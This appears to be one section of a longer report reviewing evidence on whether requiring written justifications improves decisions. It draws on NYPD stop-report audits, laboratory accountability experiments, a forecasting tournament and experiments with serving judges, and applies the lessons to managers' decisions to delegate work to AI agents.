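All of the New York figures come from forms officers filled in about their own stops. If officers had still made all 1,000 stops in the example but left 300 of the unsuccessful ones unreported, the database would show the same rise from 3.5% to 5%. For underreporting alone to raise the recorded rate from 3.5% to 4.5%, officers would have had to stop reporting about 22% of their weapon stops, all of them unsuccessful. A company that counted only the AI delegations its managers entered on a form could be misled in the same way.

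Mummolo considered whether officers had started to file failed weapon stops under other suspected crimes. If they had, stops for other crimes should have increased and produced weapons less often. Those stops instead decreased, and the share that produced weapons barely changed, which is strong evidence against relabelling.

Officers may have left some stops unreported, which is harder to rule out. Mummolo argues that hiding a stop from a supervisor was riskier than reporting one that had found nothing, especially in a city with what one officer called "basically a camera on every block". The officers also thought uniformed colleagues were less likely to hide stops, because a member of the public could identify them in a complaint. The results were nearly the same when Mummolo looked only at uniformed officers, who made about 70% of the stops.

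Later audits make these arguments less reassuring. The court that ruled against the city in 2013 appointed an independent monitor, whose team has since checked officers' reports against video from their body cameras. Denerstein (2024), in *Underreporting of Terry Stops by the NYPD*, describes an audit of 900 videos from each year. Officers label these encounters by level. At Level 1 they are asking for information, at Level 2 they have some suspicion but the person is free to leave, and Level 3 is a Terry stop, for which they must file a stop report. The monitor's team decided for itself which encounters were really Terry stops. These are the results for 2023:

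| Officer's label | Videos checked | Terry stops found | With a stop report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 400 | 52 | 9 |
| Level 3 | 100 | 64 | 62 |
| No level given | 200 | 7 | 2 |

When officers called an encounter a stop, they almost always reported it. Most of the missing reports were for stops they had labelled Level 2. Some officers may have believed that the person was free to go, but Denerstein, the current monitor, says that others may have chosen the lower label to avoid the report. Choosing a label for that reason resembles a doctor recording a different diagnosis to avoid the antibiotic alert. Even ordinary patrol officers had reported only 50 of their 76 stops, although their own cameras had recorded all of the unreported ones.

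The sample deliberately included a large number of Level 2 videos, so its overall reporting rate of 59% doesn't apply to the whole city. The NYPD Monitor has since adjusted the results to match the actual mix of encounters and found that officers reported 60% of their stops in 2022 and 82% in both 2024 and 2025, leaving more than 5,500 stops unreported in 2025. A law that took effect in July 2024 may have contributed to the improvement. According to the Legal Defense Fund's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*, the law requires officers to report lower-level encounters as well, so labelling a stop as Level 2 no longer lets them avoid all the paperwork.

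Even encounters that officers labelled as stops may be less well documented than the table suggests. ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), for which judges reviewed body-camera video, found no report for 23% of the people stopped in such encounters. This figure could differ from the table's partly because it counts people, and one encounter can involve several.

These audits describe the department about ten years after the order. The previous monitor, Peter Zimroth, had found "substantial evidence" of unreported stops in 2016 to 2019, according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *Monitor* (2021). In August 2013, the judge in the case noted in *Opinion and Order* (Scheindlin, 2013) that recorded stops in the first three months of that year were 51% lower than a year earlier, but that unrecorded stops might have risen because of misleading training. *Simulating Reform* (2026)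 questions whether the programme ended at all, although recorded stops had dropped below 10,000 by 2020.

None of this shows that officers began hiding stops on 5 March 2013. A steady level of underreporting would not create a jump on that day, though the long-term decline in recorded stops leaves much more room for error than the immediate change that Mummolo measured. But the order gave officers a new reason to hide weak stops at the same time as it gave them a reason to avoid making such stops. The later audits show that underreporting on the necessary scale is possible in this department, even when stops are recorded on camera. Officers probably did give up many weak stops, and the recorded hit rate probably overstates, by an unknown amount, how much better the remaining stops were.

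Supervisors also may not have kept reading the reasons closely. In early 2013 officers expected them to go through the reasons "with a fine-tooth comb", as one officer told Mummolo. The monitor later examined special units called Neighborhood Safety Teams, whose officers were still stopping too many people unlawfully. The resulting report called oversight by precinct-level supervisors "inadequate at all levels", according to Newsday. Like the doctors, officers may stop expecting scrutiny if nobody reads their reasons.

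## Experiments on people who expect to justify themselves

The rules for doctors and police officers did three things at once: they made people write something, reminded them what they were supposed to do, and created a record that someone might read. In a laboratory, psychologists can give everyone the same task and tell only some participants that they will have to explain their answers, which isolates the effect of that expectation.

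Philip Tetlock, then a psychologist at Berkeley, ran a series of these experiments in the 1980s. Several suggested that accountability improves judgement. In one, participants predicted how other people had answered a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate and judged more realistically how often they were right, as Tetlock and Boettger (1989) recount in *Accountability*. But by the end of the decade Tetlock had also found that accountability could make people conform, defend their existing views more firmly, or give too much weight to irrelevant facts.

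### Early and late notice

In Tetlock's best-known test of timing, from 1983, 72 students acted as jurors in the case of a Mr Grey, who was suspected of murder. They all read the same evidence, but in different orders. Students who didn't expect to explain their verdict gave too much weight to what they read first (a primacy effect), so they thought Grey more likely to be guilty if the incriminating evidence came at the beginning.

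Students who learned before reading that they would have to justify their verdict didn't make this mistake, and they also remembered more of the evidence. Those who learned this only after reading still showed the primacy effect. Both groups had as much reason to want to look fair, so that motive evidently wasn't enough to prevent the effect. The early notice seems to have worked by making people read more carefully.

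A report from Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business describes more recent research with similar findings. The research drew on managers' recollections of real decisions, hypothetical scenarios, and Supreme Court cases that raised an issue the justices had decided before. Increasing accountability seemed to be less effective after a person had given in to a bias, possibly because of pride.

The broadest systematic review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and finds that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals make decisions. Schillemans (2022) reports in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* that 83% of the psychological research was done in the lab and 73% used student samples. The effects were consistently larger for students than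 for professionals, so the typical laboratory result probably overstates the effect in a workplace.

Schillemans therefore adapted the murder case for people who make such judgements for a living. A semi-public organisation had gone bankrupt, and participants had to estimate how likely it was that its chief executive had mismanaged it. They read 18 pieces of evidence, nine for mismanagement and nine against, and couldn't take notes or go back. In the first two samples (86 students and 77 regulatory professionals), Schillemans told randomly chosen participants that someone would assess their judgements. This had no effect, and conversations afterwards showed that some people had missed or ignored the message.

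In a third sample, of 85 judges and other legal professionals, some were told that they might have to explain themselves face to face to the peers and professors in the room, a simpler message that was harder to overlook. They recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer factual errors than the rest, but they were no more likely to weigh the evidence in connected prose instead of listing it in bullet points.

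This partly confirms Tetlock's result, since better recall doesn't necessarily mean a better verdict. The stronger message also went to a different group of people, so it's unclear whether the wording or the audience caused the difference between the samples. Still, a company shouldn't expect much from putting "your reasons may be reviewed" in small print under a text box.

### Known and unknown audiences

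Whether people know what their reader thinks matters as much as when they learn about the reader. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. They promised some participants complete confidentiality and told the others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of those who expected a conversation learned nothing about the other participant, some learned that the person was consistently liberal, and some learned that the person was consistently conservative.

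The experiment also had half the participants write down their thoughts on an issue before rating their position on it, and the other half afterwards. All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, so the experiment tests the effect of when people write their reasons separately from the effect of when they learn that they will need them.

Two coders scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A text that condemned the death penalty as barbaric and considered nothing else would score 1. A text that recognised both the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person would score 3. Higher scores required the writer to work out how such considerations relate to each other. The table also gives people's average position on the issues, where 7 is the most liberal.

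| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position taken first | Position, thoughts written first | Position, position taken first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People's thinking was clearly more rounded only when they wrote before taking a position and didn't know the listener's views. They seem to have prepared for objections from any direction because they couldn't guess which answer would be acceptable. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism. Even so, the average score of 2.05 was well below the score for fairly recognising two sides.

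Accountability had the opposite effect when people took a position before writing down their thoughts. Their thoughts were simpler and more one-sided than those of people who had nobody to answer to. Committing to a position did not cause this by itself, because people who were guaranteed confidentiality scored about the same in either order. People wrote to defend their position only when they had already committed to it and expected to answer to someone.

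People who wrote first for a listener with known views moved towards those views, whichever side the listener was on. The shift shrank but didn't disappear when Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for the thoughts that people had written down privately, so some participants had apparently persuaded themselves of part of the listener's position rather than simply flattering the listener. The National Academies draw the same distinction in a chapter on accountability for intelligence analysts, noting that the choice of audience can change what analysts say they think or how they actually think.

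The shift did not occur among people who had already taken a position, which makes it hard to choose whether a form should ask for the rationale or the decision first. Writing the rationale first can help prevent rationalisation, but if the reader is a boss known to be enthusiastic about AI, it may also give a manager the opportunity to adopt the boss's view. Putting the decision first avoids that but makes the text more one-sided.

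Professionals also respond to known audiences. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with staff recruited from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the literature and concluded that people think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming any opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The effect also depends on people believing that the audience cares about accuracy, is more interested in how they reached their judgement than in a particular result, knows something about the subject, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

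The experiments on Mr Grey and on the four political issues support the first two conditions directly. The other conditions are harder to isolate, but the reasoning is simple. People can satisfy an uninformed reader with a weak argument, and they may put their effort into protecting themselves if the reader seems to be prying.

Few real rules meet all these conditions. Tetlock told Government Executive in a 2017 interview, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." That sounds much more pessimistic than the systematic review, which reports many desirable effects. One explanation is that laboratories tend to test a favourable form of accountability. In typical experiments on reducing bias, participants know as little as possible about what their audience wants, whereas employees usually have a good idea of what their manager wants.

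The doctors and police officers, however, changed their behaviour under rules that broke some of these conditions. The antibiotic alert showed doctors which answer the guideline recommended, and officers wrote their explanations after the stop. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions are about getting people to think better, but a rule that makes people conform can also improve decisions if the view they conform to is correct, as it was for antibiotics and the common cold. Most decisions to hand work to an AI agent have no comparable guideline, so whether requiring reasons helps depends more on how well the manager thinks.

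### Irrelevant information and choices that are easy to defend

Even under good conditions, more thinking can make a judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict the grades of a student named Robert. Everyone learned whether Robert studied 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read details that nearly everyone in a separate group had rated as useless for predicting grades, such as that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month. Others got additional details that were informative. Half the students knew in advance that they would have to discuss in a recorded interview how they had used the information. The other half were guaranteed confidentiality.

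Earlier research had found a "dilution effect", in which irrelevant details make people's predictions more cautious, as if the details weakened the useful evidence. The table gives the average distance between the predicted grade and 3.0, the average grade at Berkeley. A larger number means bolder predictions.

| What participants knew about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
| --- | --- | --- |
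| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and details pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and details pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The irrelevant details reduced the boldness of the predictions by about 45% among students who did not have to justify themselves, and by about 82% among those who did. Reluctance to commit does not fully explain this difference, because accountable students made slightly bolder predictions when all the evidence pointed in one direction. They used all the information they had, whether or not it was useful. The same thing happened when they estimated how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser.

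The students could reasonably have assumed that the researchers wouldn't mention tennis unless it mattered. The researchers had told them that they might not find the information useful, but participants who expect an interview about the evidence may still feel obliged to use it. A manager who has to fill a page on why an AI agent should do a job could feel the same obligation. The manager might then consider how many employees already use the agent, or a competitor's press release about it, and give less weight to the one fact that should decide the question, such as the lack of a backup.

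Having to give reasons can also do harm by favouring options that are easy to defend. Itamar Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied how consumers choose between products when they are unsure what they prefer. Suppose shoppers are torn between a cheap, basic camera and a better, more expensive one. If the shop adds a third camera that is better and more expensive still, more of them choose the middle one, because they can easily justify it as a sensible compromise. This is called the compromise effect.

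Simonson also tested what happens when the shop adds a camera plainly worse than one of the originals. The original that beats it becomes more popular, which is called the attraction effect. This effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. The evidence that having to justify a choice makes it worse is therefore clearer for the attraction effect than for the compromise effect. Later researchers have repeatedly found the compromise effect but have had trouble reproducing the attraction effect when people see or taste real products instead of comparing numbers in a table.

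For *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) studied how people judge things after analysing their reasons, without an audience to satisfy. They asked students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of about 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). For students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was only about 0.11. In a second study, students rated college courses they could take, and those who analysed their reasons again made choices further from expert opinion.

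Wilson and Schooler think people focus on the reasons that come to mind most easily and are simplest to put into words, which may have little to do with what they would otherwise have liked. A taster can write that a jam is "too lumpy" without having cared about lumps until asked. It's debatable whether disagreeing with an expert about jam is a mistake, but that objection applies less to the course study, because students bear the consequences of choosing a course badly.

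McMackin and Slovic's experiment suggests that this damage occurs only in intuitive judgements. Deciding whether an AI agent's draft condolence letter has the right tone might be such a judgement.

### A forecasting tournament with three kinds of accountability

Laboratory sessions usually last less than an hour, so they can't show whether accountable people learn from experience. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed forecasters through a tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. They could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. The forecasters gave probabilities, could add written rationales, and could update each forecast until its question closed.

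The main experiment had 1,850 participants, almost all of them college graduates. They first received 90 minutes of training in forecasting methods, such as looking up how often similar events had happened in the past. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. People in the outcome accountability group were judged only on the accuracy of their forecasts. Those in the process accountability group were judged only on the quality of their forecasting process, so bad luck could not lower their scores. The hybrid group was judged equally on both. A fourth group, with no accountability, took part on a separate platform.

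Chang and colleagues scored forecasters on their reasoning process. Half of the score came from four behaviours: how often forecasters updated each forecast, how many links they put in their rationales, how many news stories they opened, and how many rationales they marked as especially useful. These behaviours had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament. The researchers told forecasters the general method but not the exact measures, which must have made the score harder to game.

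The other half came from forecasters in a different part of the tournament, who weren't competing with the writers. They rated the rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for insightful application of the training. About 11 of them rated each rationale, without knowing who had written it or what probability it supported. The researchers corrected for raters who were generally harsh or lenient, and sent the writers monthly feedback with examples of good rationales.

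A few forecasters still submitted boilerplate rationales, made up entirely of standard phrases from a drop-down menu. The researchers excluded these rationales, about 60% of which came from one person.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a forecast:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that happens, and so 25% to its not happening, scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. To compare the groups, Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the average:

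| Group | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Main experiment: outcome | 0.277 |
| Main experiment: hybrid | 0.297 |
| Main experiment: process | 0.330 |
| Separate platform: outcome | 0.282 |
| Separate platform: no accountability | 0.411 |

Holding forecasters accountable for outcomes produced more accurate forecasts than holding them accountable for process. The two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the process group fell behind on later ones. Overall, the outcome group scored about as well as someone who always gave 63% to the correct answer on yes-or-no questions, compared with 59% for the process group. The difference was smaller for individual forecasters than for group averages, and under one of the two accuracy measures it was not significant overall.

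This contradicts the usual advice that people should answer for their process, which was one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Chang and colleagues suggest that people judged on results were freer to experiment and find out what worked, while people judged on process stayed close to the guidelines. Forecasters who reported using the guidelines were more accurate in every group, but rewarding people for using them did not produce the same advantage. Perhaps thoughtful forecasters use good methods without a reward, and rewards mostly lead other people to use them mechanically.

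In the tournament, researchers judged the process group on their reasons and the outcome group on their results. The outcome group could write rationales too, so the tournament did not compare people who wrote reasons with people who didn't. The outcome group also got an accuracy score each time a question was settled, about three times a month. The process group found out what had happened but did not get detailed accuracy scores until the season was over. Some of the outcome group's advantage may have come from seeing those scores during the season.

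The finding that any accountability is better than none is less secure. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the participants in that comparison were not well matched. The group without accountability also received no training or feedback. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, because untrained people in the main experiment who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.269, about the same as their trained counterparts. The lack of feedback might explain it, because people have trouble improving when they never find out how well they are doing.

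Process accountability did have one clear benefit, for people who read the forecasters' rationales. They changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of readings of the process group's rationales, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group's and 8.2% for the outcome group's. Across all groups, 85% of these changes made the reader's forecast more accurate. The average improvement per change was about the same for each group's rationales, so the process group's advantage came from prompting more changes. At those rates, 1,000 readings would lead to about 90 helpful changes with the process group's rationales and about 70 with the outcome group's.

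Individual members of the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group, and the hybrid group's rationales were almost as persuasive as the process group's. A company could copy this approach by asking managers why they are delegating a task to an AI agent and later checking how it turned out. That would be easiest for small, frequent tasks with clear results. The forecasters had more than 130 questions with definite answers to learn from, and Chang and colleagues leave open whether outcome accountability would work as well with fewer chances to learn. A manager who authorises one irreversible deletion a year gets very little feedback on outcomes, and it comes too late.

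### Simple and complex tasks

Other experiments suggest that the better kind of accountability depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability consistently produced better judgements than outcome accountability on relatively simple tasks. It encouraged people to analyse what each piece contributed. The advantage didn't carry over to more complex tasks, where people have to interpret the pieces in combination.

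The most recent meta-analysis of such results, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), combines nine experiments from seven studies, including the tournament. Overall, people performed about equally well under the two kinds of accountability. Outcome accountability was better on complex tasks by about half a standard deviation, a moderate difference, while process accountability was better on simple tasks by nearly a full standard deviation, a large one.

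Those figures look more precise than they are. The simple group contains only three experiments, and results within each group still disagree strongly, so task complexity doesn't explain most of the variation. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated the complexity of the tasks, and they rated inventing ideas for new products as the simplest. The published list of experiments also seems to contain a mistake. It gives one computer simulation the same group sizes as the forecasting tournament, and the listed sizes add up to 1,362 participants, although the article reports 1,080. The general pattern is plausible and fits the earlier studies, but the pooled numbers are too unreliable to base a policy on.

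Either kind of accountability may also have a drawback that is harder to measure. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, criticises the research for neglecting what people infer from these rules about how their evaluators see them. An experienced engineer who suddenly has to fill in a form explaining every use of an AI agent may conclude that the company doesn't trust its engineers, and respond to that more than to the form.

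### Explaining how something works instead of listing reasons

How the question is worded could matter as much as who will read the answer. Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked Americans about policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. People tend to overestimate how well they understand such policies. Participants who had to explain step by step how a policy would produce its effects lowered their ratings of their own understanding, and their positions became more moderate. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing a policy did not moderate other participants' positions.

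The explanation was appealing. People can give reasons for a policy without knowing how it works, by citing a value or repeating something they have heard, but it's much harder for them to describe a mechanism without noticing what they don't understand. If the result were reliable, a form for delegating to AI should ask "How will the agent do this, and what happens at each step?" rather than "Why do you want to do this?"

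Half of the result has held up. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments with about 1,000 people in total. They published their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. Participants who explained how a policy worked again reported that they understood it less well than they had thought, but they kept their positions.

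Political opinions may be an unusually hard test, because people hold them out of identity and loyalty as well as beliefs about consequences. Managers with no attachment to a plan for cutting the storage bill might be quicker to change it after finding a gap in their understanding. Asking how the agent will do the work would probably make some managers notice that they don't know which files it can reach. We can't predict from these experiments whether they would then narrow the task, ask an engineer, or start the agent anyway.

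## Judges who write their reasons before deciding

In Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their views to someone wrote more one-sidedly once they had committed to a position. Judges may have the same problem, because they often form a view of a case well before they start to write. Several experiments with serving judges have tested whether writing the reasons first makes decisions fairer.

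### The robbery victim and the bribe

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports three studies of judges in China. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016), a doctoral dissertation, gives detailed results for an earlier version of the first two studies. The participants were 145 judges attending training classes in Zhejiang province.

The judges read about a case in which two men robbed a Ms Long of a handbag containing 80,360 yuan as she drove out of her garage. The men fled on an accomplice's motorcycle. Ms Long chased them in her car and knocked them down, and one of them died. The judges had to choose between legitimate self-defence, which meant an acquittal, and excessive self-defence, which meant manslaughter. They then chose a sentence.

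About half the judges also read that Ms Long was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited the same day. The bribe would be dealt with in a separate trial and had no bearing on whether she had defended herself lawfully. The researchers added these details to make the judges dislike her.

Liu also randomly varied what happened before the verdict. Some judges decided directly, with no time limit. Others first had to write down the legal and factual reasons that could justify each of the two verdicts. The rest had to wait at least a minute, which they could use to reread the case and think. The table shows the average sentence in years.

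| Before the verdict | Judges | Bribe mentioned | No bribe mentioned | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decided directly | 51 | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 46 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited a minute | 41 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The bribe nearly tripled the sentence among judges who decided directly, but added about four months among those who wrote their reasons first. The near tripling would probably have surprised most of the judges, since 73% of those who answered a question about the influence of their feelings said that feelings never affected their decisions or did so only in extreme circumstances.

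The sample is too small to be sure that writing reduced the bias. The bribe had a statistically clear effect of 1.30 years on judges who decided directly, compared with 0.34 years on judges who wrote first. The 2018 article describes the judges who wrote first as significantly less affected, but in the dissertation the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The estimated reduction is 0.96 years with a standard error of 0.53, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about two years to a very slight increase.

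With the bribe, the conviction rate was 15 percentage points higher among judges who decided directly, 14 points higher among those who waited, and 3 points lower among those who wrote their reasons first. The verdicts are harder to interpret because all of these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Thinking time, legal habits and readers

If the judges' sentences are a reliable measure, waiting a minute helped as much as writing. Judges who decided directly took 206 seconds on average, compared with 284 for those who had to wait and 322 for those who wrote. Liu infers that writing helps by making judges deliberate. If so, a company might get the same benefit from a pause before an AI agent starts work, although the evidence for waiting is even weaker than the evidence for writing.

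Writing could also have reduced the effect of the bribe by making judges pay less attention to the defendant's past in general. To check this, Liu gave the same judges a case about a waiter who stole 23,172 yuan after going three months without pay. Some read that he had recently been in prison for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. His record added about a year to the sentence whether the judges decided directly or wrote first, so writing did not stop them from using relevant information. But in the theft case, Liu asked judges why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate, whereas in the robbery case they had to argue for both verdicts. Arguing for both sides may be what weakens a bias, and most forms with a "Reason" box don't require that.

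The reasons also may not need to be about the case. In another experiment in the dissertation, 77 judges had to decide whether a man could leave his estate to his mistress instead of his wife. Forty of them first had to explain an obscure, unrelated principle of German property law. Of those, 27 upheld the will, compared with 17 of the other 37. The difference is only marginally significant, but it suggests that any demanding legal exercise may put judges in a more legalistic frame of mind.

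Liu found no sign that expecting readers changed judges' decisions. About 50 judges decided an insurance claim, and those who learned that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning decided much as the others did. The students would not know the judges' names, though, so nobody's reputation was at stake. Being watched was probably the main influence on the doctors and police officers. The judges in the robbery experiment had no superior or higher court to satisfy, so any benefit from writing probably came from the thinking it prompted.

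### A Swedish test of reasons for and against

In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tried a similar two-sided exercise in Sweden. They wrote to all 667 professional judges at the country's municipal courts and analysed 239 replies. They also had replies from 372 lay judges, who have no legal education and decide criminal cases with a professional judge.

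The participants read about an assault trial in which a witness, Tony T, had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences. They had to say how much this counted against Tony's credibility. Before answering, some had to write down why the conviction would affect his credibility and why it would not.

Among professional judges, 24% of those who answered directly (35 of 143) held the conviction against Tony at least somewhat, compared with 21% of those who wrote reasons first (20 of 96). Seven judges in the direct group said it was "clearly" or "strongly" to Tony's disadvantage, and none who wrote reasons did. Among lay judges, the shares were almost the same, at 37% without the exercise and 38% with it. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that the exercise reduced the weight professional judges gave to the conviction, which they call weak evidence.

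Even that may be too generous. Fewer judges returned the longer questionnaire, and the researchers excluded anyone who ignored the request for reasons, so the 96 who remained may already have been unusually careful. The experiment also had no agreed right answer. Zenker and colleagues counted any fall in the weight given to the conviction as a reduction in bias, but a court might have good reason to consider a witness's conviction for arms trafficking.

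There was little apparent bias to remove, so a larger sample would not have helped much. Zenker and colleagues calculate that confirming such a small effect would take nearly 13 million participants. They seem to have miscalculated, since the effect size they report implies roughly 13,000. Even 13,000 is about 20 times the number of professional judges in Sweden's municipal courts.

### Finding a legal argument for a biased result

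Other experiments give much less cause to trust written reasons. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, again found that irrelevant facts swayed serving Chinese judges. The judges justified the results with ordinary legal techniques. Some interpreted a legal concept to suit the outcome or found grounds for saying that a law did or did not apply. Others accepted or denied that one event had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, or drew different conclusions from the same facts.

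Ms Long's case makes this easy. Chinese law excuses a defensive act against an "ongoing" robbery. A judge who dislikes her can write that the robbery ended when the men got away on the motorcycle, while one who sympathises can write that it continued for as long as they had her bag. Either judge can make a respectable argument without mentioning the bribe.

Written reasons can also leave out a legitimate influence. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) ran an experiment on how Chinese judges use precedents, which they are not allowed to cite as the basis for a judgment. In surveys, most judges had said precedents played little or no role. In the experiment, the judges spent more time reading precedents than statutes. The precedents seem to have significantly influenced their decisions, but the judges rarely mentioned them in their written reasons.

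Written reasons restrain a bias in one set of experiments and disguise it in another. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, compares the two findings and points to the timing. Judges can rationalise a biased decision afterwards, but having to state their reasons before deciding reduces the bias.

A judge who has to argue for both verdicts before choosing one may notice that a bribe doesn't belong in either argument. But a judge who has already settled on a harsh sentence only needs lawful grounds for it, and can usually find them. The written reasons could look the same in both cases, so an appeal court could not tell from them alone whether writing them had restrained the judge's bias or covered it up.

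The experiments only suggest this explanation, because none of them tests it directly. The robbery experiment compared judges who wrote first with judges who had written nothing, so it can't show what writing afterwards does. Another experiment in Liu's dissertation does compare the two orders. In the case they judged, a poor man was rushing his pregnant wife to hospital to give birth when his motorcycle hit someone, who spent 56 days in hospital. The law required full compensation, which was more than the man could easily afford. Of the 44 judges who gave a verdict and then their reasons, 32% ordered him to pay in full, compared with 65% of the 37 who gave their reasons first.

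That difference is large and statistically clear. But the judges who wrote afterwards had already decided, so writing their reasons couldn't affect their verdicts. In effect, this is another comparison between writing and not writing before a decision. All the judges also read the same sympathetic story, so the experiment can't show whether writing first reduced the influence of sympathy or made judges stricter in general.

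Judges who wrote their reasons afterwards were also more confident in their verdicts than those who wrote first (69% compared with 56%). Liu takes this as a sign that they had used their reasons to convince themselves. In the robbery experiment, however, judges who wrote no reasons were also more confident than those who wrote first (72% compared with 64%). Perhaps writing reasons before deciding a close case makes judges less confident by showing them how close it is.

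A direct test would randomly assign judges to see or not see an irrelevant detail, and to write their reasons before deciding, after deciding or not at all. Lawyers who didn't know the assignments could then try to identify the biased decisions from the written reasons.

### When the rule and justice conflict

In the motorcycle case, writing first moved judges towards the legal rule and away from sympathy. Katz and Zamir studied this shift in four preregistered experiments using "hard cases", in which a formal rule leads to a result that seems unjust. According to *Judicial Decision Making*, Bar-Ilan University's summary of Katz's research, judges who justify their decisions in writing tend to follow formal rules more closely and rely less on notions of fairness.

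One likely reason is that a rule is easy to write down. "The law requires full compensation" is a complete explanation. It's much harder to explain why someone should pay less because his wife was in labour, and exactly how much less. A judge may have a good sense of what would be fair and still choose the rule because it is easier to defend, much as Simonson's shoppers chose cameras they could justify.

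Following the rule more closely improves a decision only if the rule is right for the case. In the motorcycle case it arguably was, since the injured man had lost his income through no fault of his own. But suppose a company has a rule that staff should delete files nobody has opened for seven years. A manager who has to justify giving this job to an AI agent can cite the rule. That would usually be a good reason, but not if the files include an archive that a court has ordered the company to keep.

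One argument for applying rules strictly, even when they seem harsh, is that an exception for a sympathetic person may spread to cases that don't deserve one. Katz and Zamir therefore also examined how a court's departure from a rule in a hard case affects later decisions in easy cases.

Following the rule isn't a reliable sign of careful thought, either. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which time pressure made law students more likely to follow the law straightforwardly. Researchers also don't always treat the strict answer as the thoughtful one. In another of Liu's experiments, the defendant was a kidnapped businessman who had killed an innocent person to save himself and his nephew. Liu counted acquittal as the less impulsive verdict, though many judges would disagree. The robbery experiment avoids this problem because the bribe shouldn't change Ms Long's sentence, whatever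 the correct sentence is.

### From a short case to a real court

All of these experiments used invented cases. Engel argues that this artificiality is necessary because researchers have to remove most of the context to exclude other explanations. Liu's judges read a few paragraphs on a laptop or phone during a class and decided within minutes, and their decisions didn't send anyone to prison. The judges in the motorcycle experiment were attending a course on academic writing, so they may have been unusually comfortable putting arguments on paper.

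Judges in real cases have more evidence, more time and a stronger incentive to be right than participants in experiments. They usually face the possibility of an appeal, which made decisions more accurate in an experiment that Engel cites. Discussing the bribe experiment, Liu suggests that the extra time, the stronger incentives and the writing of reasons all make real judges more careful, so bias may be less serious than earlier experiments implied. But Liu also argues that in the motorcycle case and others like it, the artificial setting and low stakes should have made emotional but irrelevant facts easier to ignore. That's possible, but judges with little at stake also have less reason to resist their feelings.

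A bigger problem for a reason requirement is that a real trial may have no separate stage before the decision. A judge who has listened to witnesses for a week has probably started to favour one side before writing a word. Putting the reasons above the verdict in the judgment doesn't change that. Similarly, putting the "Reason" box at the top of a form doesn't make managers state their reasons before deciding if they open the form after choosing the AI agent.

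Judges sometimes have law clerks write their opinions. The third study in Liu's 2018 article imitated this practice and found that delegating the writing reinforced biases, the opposite of what happened when judges wrote their own reasons before deciding. A judge who delegates the writing doesn't test the argument, but still receives a competent defence of the result.

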